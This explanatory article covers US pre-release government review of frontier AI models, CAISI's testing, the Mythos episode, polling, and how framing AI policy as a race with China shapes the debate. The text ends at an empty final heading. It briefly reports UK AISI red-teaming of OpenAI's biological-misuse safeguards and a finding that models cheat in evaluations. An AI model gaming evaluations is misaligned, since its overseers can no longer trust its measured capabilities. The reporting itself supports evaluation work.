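# How Rivalry Between Countries Shapes National Debates on AI Safety Policy

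## What pre-release review of AI models is, and why it became a political question

In pre-release review, a government, or someone acting for it, examines an AI model before the developer makes it widely available. The debate concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Only a few companies build them, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the United States, review began in 2024 as a technical arrangement between a small government office and two of these companies. By May 2026 it had become a political dispute over whether the government should be able to hold a model back, and how the delay might hurt the country against its rivals.

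There is no fixed list of frontier models, because the leading models keep getting more capable. In late 2024, US government testers gave OpenAI's o1, then one of the leading models, 40 public exercises in computer security. It solved 45% of them, according to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. By July 2026, the strongest American models were completing an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, as American and British testers reported in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack. The two exercises differ too much to give a rate of progress, but they suggest why officials can learn little about a new model from a review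 of an old one.

### What examiners do with a model

The o1 review is a useful case because the testers publicly described their methods. Teams from the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart, now called the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had access to the model for a limited period and gave OpenAI their findings before the model's public release. They tested its skills in computer security, biology, and software and AI development.

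In some tests, the testers put questions to o1, another model graded most of the answers, and a person then checked them. In others, o1 worked as an agent, which means it was given a task and a set of software tools and proceeded step by step until it succeeded or ran out of steps. Scientists also watched it work and probed its limits by hand. Specialists from the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health, and other agencies helped the American team. These specialists know things about attacks and pathogens that a company may not, which is a large part of the case for government testing.

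The testers compared o1 with earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they mostly measured how much capability it added. They found that o1 performed about as well as the older models, though it did somewhat better on cryptography problems.

Developers frequently give examiners a version of the model with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, which hides whether the model could have carried them out. Examiners can also test the safeguards themselves. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI spent the summer of 2025 trying to get past the company's protections against biological misuse and filed more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. American testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT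 Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Much of the American testing took place after the product's release.

### What a few weeks can and cannot show

A short review can show that a model has a capability, but it provides much weaker evidence that a model lacks one. The version of o1 that the testers received handled software tools badly, so they had to adapt their own setup. NIST noted that a version better suited to tools might have scored higher on many tests. In the full technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". The institutes had measured some capabilities at one moment. Someone else would have to use those measurements to decide about release, and science can't determine who that should be.

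The July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, suggests how much testers can learn in a week. The testers published it on July 23, seven days after the model's launch and shortly before Moonshot was due to let anyone download the model. They ranked Kimi K3 well below the best American models at computer attacks and above the strongest freely downloadable model of the month before. But their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 rested on a single set of 41 tasks, and the simulated network had no defenders, so the results seem good enough for a rough ranking but not for much more.

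Models can also cheat in evaluations, a problem that extra time may not fix. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models doing this, which can make a score reflect something other than the skill being tested. OpenAI argues that ongoing work with examiners achieves more than one-off tests before a launch. Developers have an obvious interest in that view because ongoing work does not delay a product, but UK AISI's work with OpenAI in the summer of 2025 supports it. The two met about once a week for months, and OpenAI made repairs between the examiners' repeated attacks.

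### From informal access to licensing

Governments can get a look at an unreleased model in several ways, which differ mainly in who holds the power to say no.

| Arrangement | Who decides whether review takes place | What refusal costs | Can the government block release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal access | The developer, case by case | Nothing in law; possibly goodwill | No |
| Agreement with a testing body | The developer, by signing and then by cooperating | Nothing in law; possibly goodwill and useful advice | No |
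| Legal duty to test or report | The government, through a law or order | Whatever penalty the law sets | Only if the law adds that power |
| Licensing | A government agency | The developer may not lawfully release the model | Yes |

Informal access and agreements are forms of voluntary review, so a developer that declines breaks no law. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) describes informal talks between the European Union and Anthropic about testing the region's banks for security flaws. The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US government in 2024 are more formal, but Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that they are not legally binding.

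Review is mandatory when the law requires a test, whether or not the government can then stop the release. A duty to report is milder still, since officials learn that a model exists but do not necessarily examine it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to notify the government when they trained a model above a certain size, according to the May 2026 newsletter article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki.

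Licensing is the strictest form of pre-release review. It is usually compared to the rules for medicines, which a company may not sell until a regulator has approved them. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, made that comparison on May 6, 2026, when he spoke of releasing future models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

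The legal category does not always determine how free a developer is to refuse. Around the end of April 2026, when no licensing regime existed, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organizations access to an unreleased model. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* leaves open whether the company would contest the government's authority to oppose the plan. An arrangement that is voluntary in law is de facto mandatory when refusing it would be too damaging or risky, and companies that sell to the government or depend on its goodwill have the most reason to see it that way.

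### CAISI, the American examiner

In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST within the Commerce Department, tests models under these agreements. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration established after the 2023 order. In August 2024 the institute reached its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which provided for access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements.

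Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced in June 2025 that the institute would become CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but he kept the testing. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The same office that looks for dangers in American models was also to assess adversaries' AI systems, track international AI competition, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

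On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones to fit the administration's priorities. NIST said more than 40 evaluations had been completed, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The agreements cover testing both before and after release, and NIST gave no breakdown, so the total is only a rough upper limit on the number of pre-release reviews. Staff from other agencies can join the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

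CAISI is small for this work. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. One director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, a successor resigned after a few months, and the center has had no permanent head since. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear political interference with the findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of the 2026 debate took place under the old name.

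The center still publishes some research, although the Associated Press reported that it had stopped. NIST's list of publications includes a draft guide to evaluation that is open for comment until February 2027. But the public rarely gets results on particular American models. The 2025 and 2026 assessments of named models on that list concern Chinese systems.

The center's size matters for any plan to make review compulsory, because a shortage of examiners would make developers wait longer to release their models.

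### The Mythos model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public. Anthropic said that although Mythos was a general-purpose model, it was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic also published a 244-page description of the model, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

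Access went instead to a group of companies and other organizations that maintain important software, under the name Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by May 22 about 50 partners had used Mythos to find more than ten thousand serious flaws, and checking and repairing flaws had replaced finding them as the bottleneck. Attackers can use the same skill as defenders, so it matters a good deal who gets the model first. The time before general release, already used for testing, now also gave defenders a chance to make repairs.

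The government was uncomfortable that Anthropic had made this choice alone. Semafor described the concern that other models would soon have similar abilities and that their developers might be less cautious. The administration was also badly placed to deal with the company. In March it had barred the military from using Anthropic's model, after the company tried to limit the model's use for surveillance and autonomous weapons. By early May the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies bypass its own restrictions and adopt new Anthropic models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

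Mythos was probably not the only cause. A source told Axios that one government framework for security testing was being prepared before the model appeared (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). But Mythos made the matter public, and in the first week of May nearly the whole range of arrangements was under discussion at once. The options included a formal government review, while some officials wanted first access to new models without any power to block them. Hassett then brought up the FDA. The White House did not say whether developers would need its approval, and a testing requirement would have been a departure for a president who had favored a hands-off approach (Claims Journal, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

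An objection based on international rivalry came just as quickly. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* argued that mandatory pre-release tests would slow American developers and put them at a disadvantage against foreign competitors.

### Main events, 2025 and 2026

- January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.
- June 3, 2025: Lutnick announces that the US AI Safety Institute will become CAISI.
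- April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and withholds it from the public.
- May 5, 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs an executive order on AI security, nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on May 22, as noted by Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*.
- August 3, 2026: The White House says that its voluntary testing framework is final but does not disclose the text, as reported by Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.
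- September 2026: Trump asks leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, according to ABC News.
- Early November 2026: The administration declines to give key framework documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

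## What it means to frame AI policy as national competition

The objection that tests would put American developers at a disadvantage comes from national-competition framing, a wider way of talking about AI. This framing presents an AI policy choice mainly as a question of who wins a contest between countries. The word "mainly" is needed because most speeches on AI policy mention China somewhere, and a definition that counted every mention would cover nearly everybody.

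In the study of political communication, a "frame" is a choice about what to treat as central when describing an issue. A politician can describe the same AI testing plan as consumer protection, as an extension of government power, or as part of a competition with China. All of these descriptions may be accurate, but each will lead listeners to look for different facts.

The national competition frame is broader than the race argument, which holds that a government should reject or weaken a safety measure because it would make the country lose its lead. Supporters of review also use the frame, for instance when they warn that a rival could exploit an untested American model.

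### Telling the frame from its neighbors

Countries do compete in AI, and someone can say so without recommending anything. For example, American and British testers ranked Kimi K3 below the best American models in July 2026, a factual claim that better measurements could confirm or refute. A frame is harder to refute because it is a judgment about which facts matter most.

Researchers have sometimes failed to separate reports of competition in AI from arguments that use competition to justify a policy. *RheFrameDetect* (2021) describes a computer program that searches news articles for competition frames in discussions of AI. Its rules count a sentence saying that the Chinese company iFlyTek often beats Facebook, DeepMind and IBM's Watson in speech-processing competitions. They exclude a sentence saying that the US-China trade war is making China stronger, because the sentence is not about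 AI. These rules suit a program, which has to rely on the wording of the text. They seem too broad for studying policy debates, because they would treat a report of who won a competition the same as an argument for abolishing a regulation. A narrower test also requires that a government has a choice to make and that the speaker gives the competition as the main reason for one option.

An arms race is a more specific idea, in which military rivals build up weapons in response to each other. Early talk of an AI arms race often cited Vladimir Putin, who said in September 2017 that whoever led in AI "will become the leader in the world", as *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) recounts. The arms-race metaphor often appears alongside the frame of national competition, but a speaker may worry about which country sells the most AI services in Asia without thinking of weapons. The metaphor can also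 lead to a policy of restraint, since the United States and the Soviet Union responded to their nuclear arms race partly by signing treaties to limit it.

Framing AI policy as national competition is hardest to distinguish from ordinary concern for industrial competitiveness. Business groups often say that a rule will raise costs or drive companies abroad, even when their competitors are in friendly countries. One rough test is to replace the rival with an ally. If the argument loses most of its strength, it was about national rivalry. Worry about lost sales, by contrast, would be just as strong if Canadian companies stood to gain from a slow American testing program.

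Vice President JD Vance's speech at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 is a borderline case because the speech as a whole frames AI policy as national competition, but its most quoted line on regulation does not. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes that line, which warns that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and does not mention rivalry between countries. Elsewhere in the speech, Vance warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services, and said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

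Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made one statement about China that did not use the competition frame and another that did in a CNBC interview on November 20, 2026. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had just agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This statement does not use the frame because it concerns keeping people in charge of weapons. Bessent also said that the best defense against cyberattacks using "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead. That statement does use the frame because it presents staying ahead as the way to protect against attacks. Since the same person can do both, it makes more sense to classify statements than speakers.

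### How the frame changes a debate

Suppose a government is deciding whether to test a model before release. If it thinks about safety, it will compare releasing the model with and without testing, and ask how much the model could help an attacker and how often testers would notice. A government that frames the decision as national competition instead compares its own country's models with a rival's and asks which should be ahead. An unsafe model can do well in that comparison, because the rival's model might be worse or the rival might misuse it.

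In November 2026, a CBS interviewer asked Trump whether the United States should accept AI's risks in order to stay ahead of China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). The question implies that the country must give up safety to keep its lead. Someone who thinks a particular test would take a week and catch serious flaws has to dispute that premise before answering.

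The frame also shifts the burden of proof. Under drug-style licensing, a company has to show that its model is safe. Someone who accepts the frame is more likely to ask supporters of testing to show that it won't make the country lose its lead. This is very hard to show because it depends on how fast the rival would have moved and what the developer would have done with the time, and nobody can observe what would have happened under the other policy. Opponents of testing lack the same evidence, but the frame doesn't require them to provide it. Abiri describes the underlying assumption as the belief that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight.

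When AI policy is framed as a race, delay looks like the main drawback of safety review. Review has other drawbacks, since examiners might leak a company's secrets or miss a danger and give false reassurance. It also has benefits, such as fixing the flaws that testers find. These effects are harder to express as gains or losses in a contest between countries than a month's delay is. The race framing also makes different kinds of delay seem alike, though releasing a finished model later may do little to slow development of the next one. Still, people who talk only about safety tend to give time too little weight. If the contest is close, a long wait for review could matter a good deal.

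Private companies build the models on which a national lead depends, so they can present harm to themselves as harm to the country. This claim is sometimes true, but a company benefits from making it either way, so a careful listener would want evidence from someone with less to gain. Companies also differ in what they ask for. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI both indicated they favored the voluntary testing plan that Trump postponed on May 21, 2026.

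### The frame in American politics, 2018 to 2026

A well-known early example concerned antitrust. When Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate in April 2018 about the company's handling of personal data, an Associated Press photographer took a picture of his notes. They included a prepared answer in case a senator proposed breaking up the company: American technology companies were a "key asset for America", and a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies. The notes had nothing to do with AI safety, but they contained the same race argument that was later made about AI developers.

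China had given such arguments some basis in July 2017, when its government set the aim of leading the world in AI technology by 2030. In March 2025, responding to the Trump administration's request for suggestions for a national AI plan, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", in a passage that Abiri quotes. The company asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from state AI laws. It also wanted to keep training models on copyrighted material, and argued that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers had free access to data and American companies did not. This argument turned a copyright dispute between AI companies and the people whose work they use into a matter of national survival. Google took a milder tone but also described a "global AI competition" and said that policy would determine its outcome.

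By then the administration had adopted similar language. Abiri reads Trump's January 2025 order as treating existing AI safeguards as threats to American technological leadership, and Vance spoke in Paris the next month. In May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee, under Senator Ted Cruz, held a hearing titled *Winning the AI Race*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the senators that requiring government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous" for the country's lead. Two years earlier he had recommended to another Senate committee that the government license such models. By 2025 OpenAI had more to lose from licensing and Chinese models had improved, so his change of position doesn't show which of these influenced him.

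Later that month the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that without the ban, the United States would lose the race to China. The ban did not become law.

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan opens by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI, which it compares to the space race. It also calls for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation working alongside developers. So officials who frame AI policy as a race may still support testing, at least when it is voluntary and they see it as part of national security.

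Trump made the race argument in its simplest form on May 21, 2026. He explained the postponement by saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that. In September, he answered calls for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

In November Trump softened the argument but still made it. CBS News broadcast his interview on November 8 (*60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026), five days after the Republicans lost both houses of Congress. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, and Reuters reported that he was open to working on them with Democrats. His condition was that regulation should not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He said China had no such restrictions, which is wrong, since China requires security assessments for many public AI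 services.

Taken literally, this condition is much weaker than the one he set in May. It would allow rules that reduce the country's lead or even drop it to a close second. He probably did not mean to be so exact, and Reuters noted that the level of safeguards he would accept remained unclear.

Eleven days later, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said that governments had to manage its "bad elements" carefully. He then said that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). He said such rules would stifle the technology, which is closer to an ordinary concern for industry than to an argument about national competition. At the same talks, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump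 rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump's two statements are compatible if "guardrails" means something short of "robust regulation", but he did not say which of the two would include mandatory review.

### What scholars object to, and the reply

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race carries risks of its own, apart from those of an actual race. They argued that it can encourage governments and companies to skimp on safety and that it makes cooperation look naive. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) draws on their work to argue that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes technical precautions less likely. This is a plausible prediction about behavior, but showing that language alone had this effect would require separating its influence from that of commercial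 pressures on the same companies.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), defense analyst Paul Scharre argued against the arms-race metaphor. Academics usually define an arms race as unusually fast growth in military spending, driven by rivalry. Scharre thought military spending on AI was too small to qualify, and he saw AI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He still worried that armed forces afraid of falling behind their rivals would put AI systems into use before testing them properly.

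Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, he wrote that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in significant respects remained one. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he found that the stronger versions of the story came almost entirely from the West. Many of its promoters stood to gain from investment or looser rules. In his view, the race to build AI as capable as humans was mostly between American companies. If he is right, a testing rule that applied to all of them would do little to change their relative positions.

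The race narrative might also be self-fulfilling. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the narrative takes hold. This is possible, but Chinese leaders can also see American chip restrictions and American models, and they probably learn more from these than from speeches.

Defenders of the frame can reply that the rivalry is real and that naming it is not rhetoric, and a good deal of evidence supports them. China's 2030 goal is official policy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bank of China announcement of one trillion yuan in investment and a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States. It also quotes an account of private conversations with senior Biden officials that kept returning to China, whatever the officials said in public.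 This account counts against the idea that race talk is only a sales pitch from companies, since the officials had less to gain than companies do and were speaking privately.

This reply seems fairly strong against the word "fiction", especially by 2026, but weaker against the 2018 warning, which applies to real races too. The reality of the rivalry also establishes only the factual claim. A government could accept everything defenders say about China's ambitions and still treat a short test of a model's hacking skills as mainly a question about hackers. To justify the frame in a particular case, its users need to show that the government's choice would change the outcome of the contest enough to outweigh the other considerations.

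### Whether the frame persuades people

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of mentioning China on support for pre-release review. Such an experiment would ask a random half of respondents about a testing plan in neutral words, and ask the other half the same question with an added sentence saying that the plan could help China catch up. The effect would be the difference in support between the halves. With 1,000 respondents and support near 75%, the margin of error on that difference would be about five points, so a single poll of ordinary size could detect only a fairly large effect.

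*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people saw hypothetical policies with randomly varied features so that researchers could find out which features they preferred. The results are good evidence of what kinds of rules people like, but weaker evidence of which arguments would change their minds. Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed that AI requires regulation. Average agreement was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. Rivalry has evidently not made the American and Chinese publics less favorable to regulation than people elsewhere, though the countries differ in too many ways to isolate its effect.

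Most of the remaining evidence comes from American polls, and the wording of their questions about testing matters as much as the percentages. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, told Republican voters that Trump was considering a plan to let the government "test advanced AI systems for national security risks before they are publicly released". It then asked whether they supported or opposed the plan. Naming a Republican president probably raised their support. The poll also presented foreign rivals as a reason for testing. Its preceding question asked how worried voters were that "foreign adversaries, terrorists, criminals, or hostile governments" might exploit AI, and 83% were very or somewhat concerned.

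The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reported that the same survey offered a choice between mandatory testing, voluntary testing and no testing. The sponsor's announcement, Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*, added that Republicans wanted Trump to negotiate with China on AI.

The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, released another poll of Republican voters on May 22, the day after Trump postponed the order. Kahn's report gives the percentages but not the exact questions or the number of people polled. More respondents favored a power to block releases than favored testing, even though blocking is the stronger measure. The wording may explain this, because Kahn describes the blocking question as about models "that pose a national security threat", and a respondent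 who hears that has already been told the model is dangerous.

Polls of the wider public in June had similar results. The AI Policy Institute, which favors stronger AI rules, interviewed likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Its questionnaire described government tests of "national security risks, such as whether the models could help with cyberattacks". The accompanying *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) includes a section on the effect of wording, so the pollsters were aware of the problem. The survey company Verasight asked adults about independent review in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

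| Poll | People asked | Results on review before release |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, May 8–10, 2026 | 750 Republican voters | 77% support the testing plan; 71% prefer mandatory testing, 17% voluntary testing and 12% none |
| Future of Life Institute, reported by Kahn, May 22, 2026 | Republican voters | 79% favor government testing; 87% favor a power to block dangerous models |
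| AI Policy Institute, June 10–11, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Nearly three to one for required over voluntary review |
| Verasight, June 18–19, 2026 | 1,690 adults | 89% support independent review; 80% support a federal power to block risky systems |

Testing is popular in these polls when pollsters describe its purpose, but the results are little evidence of how well that support would survive a campaign built on fear of China. Two other polls provide better evidence because pollsters asked voters directly about the trade-off.

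In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters whether AI should be developed carefully, to manage potential risks to the United States, or rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. About eight in ten chose careful development and two in ten chose rapid development (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In April 2026, the polling company Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters, and a majority preferred stricter regulation even when the question said that it might give China the lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Both results are evidence against the idea that mentioning China is enough to turn most voters against safety rules. But neither poll had a comparison group whose question didn't mention China, so support might have been even higher without it. The Fox question also asked about the pace of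 development, and a voter could want slower development without wanting government review.

Americans care about competition with China, but two polls from the last week of September 2026 seem to disagree about how much. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults, 69% agreed that staying ahead of China is important, while 81% put safety before innovation, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The article notes that the poll does not show how people rank safety against competition with China.

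In a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. This figure may be lower than Quinnipiac's 69% because of the answer scales, since the Associated Press figure leaves out people who thought competition only somewhat important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate competition highly, so the competition frame probably appeals more to Trump's own voters. Yet Republicans also backed testing by large margins in the May polls, and most of them wanted AI kept under human control.

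Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works on American technological competition, found that people wanted both American progress in AI and rules for safety. Many of them evidently do not share the race argument's premise that the two are alternatives.

The argument also relies on listeners believing there is a lead to protect. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans which country was more advanced in developing AI. Only 12% named the United States, while 36% named China, 18% thought the two were about equal and 33% were not sure. An official who says that testing would throw away the American lead is therefore appealing to a lead that few Americans think exists. They might respond more strongly to a warning that the country needs to catch up, but none of these polls tested that.

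Persuading the public may matter less than persuading a few officials. Trump gave the lead over China as his reason for postponing the May order, but his former AI adviser David Sacks, Elon Musk and Zuckerberg had all lobbied him against it, according to Kahn. It is unclear from this episode whether he was persuaded by the argument or by the standing of the people who made it.

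## The argument that review would cost a country its lead

Sacks reportedly warned Trump by telephone on May 21, 2026 that voluntary review could become a de facto licensing system. He suggested that this would slow American AI development and give China the lead. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), who report this in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, supported the order that Trump then postponed, but they accepted that someone could sincerely think early government access would add too little security to justify the delay it would cause.

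In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. The country has a lead over its rival, and that lead matters.
2. Review delays the country's developers.
3. The delay lets the rival close part of the gap.
4. Losing that much of the lead does more harm than the review prevents.

If all four premises are true of a particular review, the government should drop or weaken it. The argument can hold even if the lead is small, since someone who thinks the gap is narrow may worry more about losing a month. It can also hold if review is useful. But it fails if any premise is false, and the evidence is much better for some premises than for others.

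### How far ahead the United States is

Researchers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese AI by finding an older American model that performs about as well as the best Chinese one, then counting the months between the two release dates.

CAISI (2026) used this approach on May 1, 2026, and put the gap at about eight months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations, treating models as students and tasks as questions. It assumed that model *i* solves task *j* with probability σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when capability equals difficulty. It then estimated the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models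 on 16 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The benchmarks covered five fields, which counted equally: computer security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tasks. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were only about two months old. On one public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and the best American model in the comparison scored 96%. On programming tasks that CAISI had kept private, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, deliberately or not, so the private results probably deserve more weight. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks in advance. Still, CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, which is a good reason to want a second estimate.

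Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Using data on models released through December 2025, Epoch found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and the leading model was American throughout.

For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. The average gap was four months. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so that figure is a usable but imperfect measure of the gap between the countries.

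Epoch AI also expressed the four-month gap as eight points on its index. It reports that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points would take nearly seven months. Both calculations are reasonable, but they can disagree because the top score rises in jumps, so the number of months depends on which American release happened to score close to the Chinese model. A difference of two or three months between estimates is therefore weak evidence that the gap has changed.

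The gap in computer security matters most for reviews that look for hacking skills. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated that these models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute considered the long attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

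Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 that same month convinced some people that the lead was nearly gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had placed above Claude Opus 4.8, a recent Anthropic flagship, in a public ranking of text models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional view that the gap was six to eight months. The headline of the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* puts the gap at a couple of weeks.

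A model can evidently be weeks behind at answering users' questions but many months behind at hacking. The joint American and British test of Kimi K3's hacking skills included 41 tasks based on real flaws in browser software. NIST reported that Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run any code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so in an average of 20 tasks.

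The evidence from the autumn is just as mixed. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that the best open-weight model scored about the same on computer security as closed models from six or seven months earlier. Three days later, the South Korean newspaper article *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the general index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, only three points below the best American model. It also listed DeepSeek second overall in a cybersecurity evaluation, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch's result. Overall, the gap seems to be about four to seven months, with a good chance that it is smaller on everyday tasks.

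These figures show how long a rival took to match what the best developers had in the past, whereas a lead is the time the rival would need to match what they have now. UK AISI also warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. There is now some evidence on that. According to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China, an American developer reported in September that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software attacks at about the level of Mythos Preview. So for this skill, Anthropic's jump gave it a lead of about five months.

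The other weakness is that release dates don't show when a company finished a model. A commenter in *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* counted less than two months between comparable public models, but thought the true gap was about six months because Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February. A forum comment is weak evidence for the dates, but the reasoning is sound. If American companies wait longer to release finished models, the gap between public models will shrink even if the gap between the companies' abilities stays the same.

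A lead of a few months can matter, at least in computer security, where UK AISI values it because it gives defenders time to prepare. This supports the first premise, but it also suggests that the lead's value depends on how the country uses it.

### What review costs in days and staff

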